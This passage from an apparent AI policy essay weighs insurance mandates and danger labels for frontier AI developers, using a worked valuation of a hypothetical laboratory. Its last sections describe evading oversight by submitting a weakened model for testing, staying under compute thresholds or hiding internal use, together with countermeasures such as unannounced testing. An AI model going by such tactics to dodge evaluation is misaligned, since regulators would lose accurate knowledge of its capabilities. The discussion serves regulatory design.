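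Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, so he has a stake in the idea, although he says the company did not fund the research. Critics point to insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Schwarcz, who defends regulation by threat, has also written with Josephine Wolff about the limits of liability and insurance for AI safety, drawing on experience with cybersecurity. Pricing is also a serious problem, because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate the odds.

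Nuclear power is again the closest precedent. US reactor operators must buy $500 million of private insurance per site and share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. But the same law caps their liability at that total, which amounts to a subsidy from anyone whose losses go uncompensated as a result. A similar cap for AI would turn the insurance requirement into a reward. An insurer owned by the leading developers could also protect them from rivals by overcharging newcomers, so a regulator would have to monitor its prices.

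### One laboratory under two schemes

The options can be tested together on a hypothetical laboratory with $20 billion of debt and inadequate safeguards. Its shares are worth $100 billion if it is at the frontier and $60 billion if it isn't. Investors are 90% sure that it is, so they value the shares at $96 billion.

Under a badly designed scheme, officials label the laboratory for its dangerous capability, impose light duties and tell government agencies to buy only from labeled developers. Under the full package, every large developer already has a funded wind-down plan and a published capability grade. Officials label the laboratory for its weak safeguards, and until it fixes them, it must wait for outside tests before each release.

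| Effect on value, $ billion | Capability label with privileges | Safeguards label in the full package |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rescue | +0.2 | 0 |
| News about capability | +3.8 | 0 |
| Shelter from rivals | +1.0 | 0 |
| Help in recruiting | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Compliance cost | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Lost customers and liability | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +4.4 | −1.6 |

The figures are invented, but they follow the earlier examples. The chance of default is 10%, and lenders would lose half their money in a default. The capability label raises the chance of a rescue by 20 percentage points and makes investors 99.4% sure that the laboratory is at the frontier. Each year, government agencies bring $100 million in extra profit and pay falls by $10 million. Light duties cost $20 million a year, and the loss of customers reduces profit by $50 million. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent yearly amount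 is worth ten times that amount today. In the package, pay rises by $10 million a year, proper safeguards cost $80 million a year, and a year of waiting for tests costs $200 million in profit.

The laboratory saves money by fixing its safeguards only if the fix gets the label removed. In that case, its total loss is $1.6 billion. If it never fixed them, it would save the $0.8 billion cost of the fix but pay for waiting every year, and its total loss would be $2.6 billion. If the label were permanent, fixing the safeguards would raise that loss to $3.4 billion, so the laboratory would do better to leave them as they were.

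Without the grades, the label on safeguards would again be evidence of capability, because officials would find inadequate safeguards more often at frontier laboratories. With the 30% and 20% rates used above, getting the label would add $1.2 billion to the laboratory's value and not getting it would subtract $0.5 billion. The laboratory would lose $0.4 billion if it waited for the label before fixing its safeguards and $1.3 billion if it fixed them in advance, so it would prefer to be labeled. With the grades, it loses $1.6 billion by waiting and only $0.8 billion, the cost of the safeguards, by fixing them in advance.

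The package leaves one reward in place. When the grades first came out, a top grade would have raised this laboratory's value by up to $4 billion. It would have raised the value of a little-known laboratory that investors thought had a 30% chance of being at the frontier by up to $28 billion. Officials could prevent these gains only by keeping the grades secret or by imposing duties that cost about as much.

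### Hidden capability and gamed thresholds

Banks have been lowering their scores for years. Many of the figures in a US bank's G-SIB score come from a single day, 31 December, and the Federal Reserve cites research showing that US G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end more than other banks do, which economists call window dressing. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Derivatives add 100 points to its score from January to November and 70 in December, and everything else adds 240. Its year-end score is 310 instead of 340, which puts it in a lower band and reduces the capital it must hold by $5 billion. An average over the year would be 337.5, which would keep the bank in the higher band. The Federal Reserve has proposed using such averages, based on daily or monthly figures, although this would mean more work for banks.

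An AI developer could similarly submit a weakened version of its model for testing, or stop training just below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to have an incentive to stay below such thresholds, and regulators to respond with burdensome audits. Testing at unannounced times, on whatever version the developer's own staff are using that day, would serve the same purpose as averaging.

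Heavy duties could also lead developers to hide what their models can do. A developer might avoid tests whose results would lead to a label, or use a model internally without telling anyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers get official approval before they train or release their most powerful models, lists unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges for such a scheme. It recommends regulating models from early in development, improving ways to track and detect large-scale computing, and strengthening protection for whistleblowers.

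This objection is stronger than it first appears, because the rewards for danger labels also encourage openness. Anthropic publicized what Mythos could do partly because it had something to gain. If officials removed that gain and added heavy duties, the next developer might say nothing. Basing duties on spending would help, since a developer could not escape them by avoiding tests. A regulator could also punish concealment much more severely than a dangerous result, and could give developers that report their own problems time to fix them before it publishes the label. But it would still need its own testers inside the laboratories, because it could no longer count on developers to advertise what they had built.
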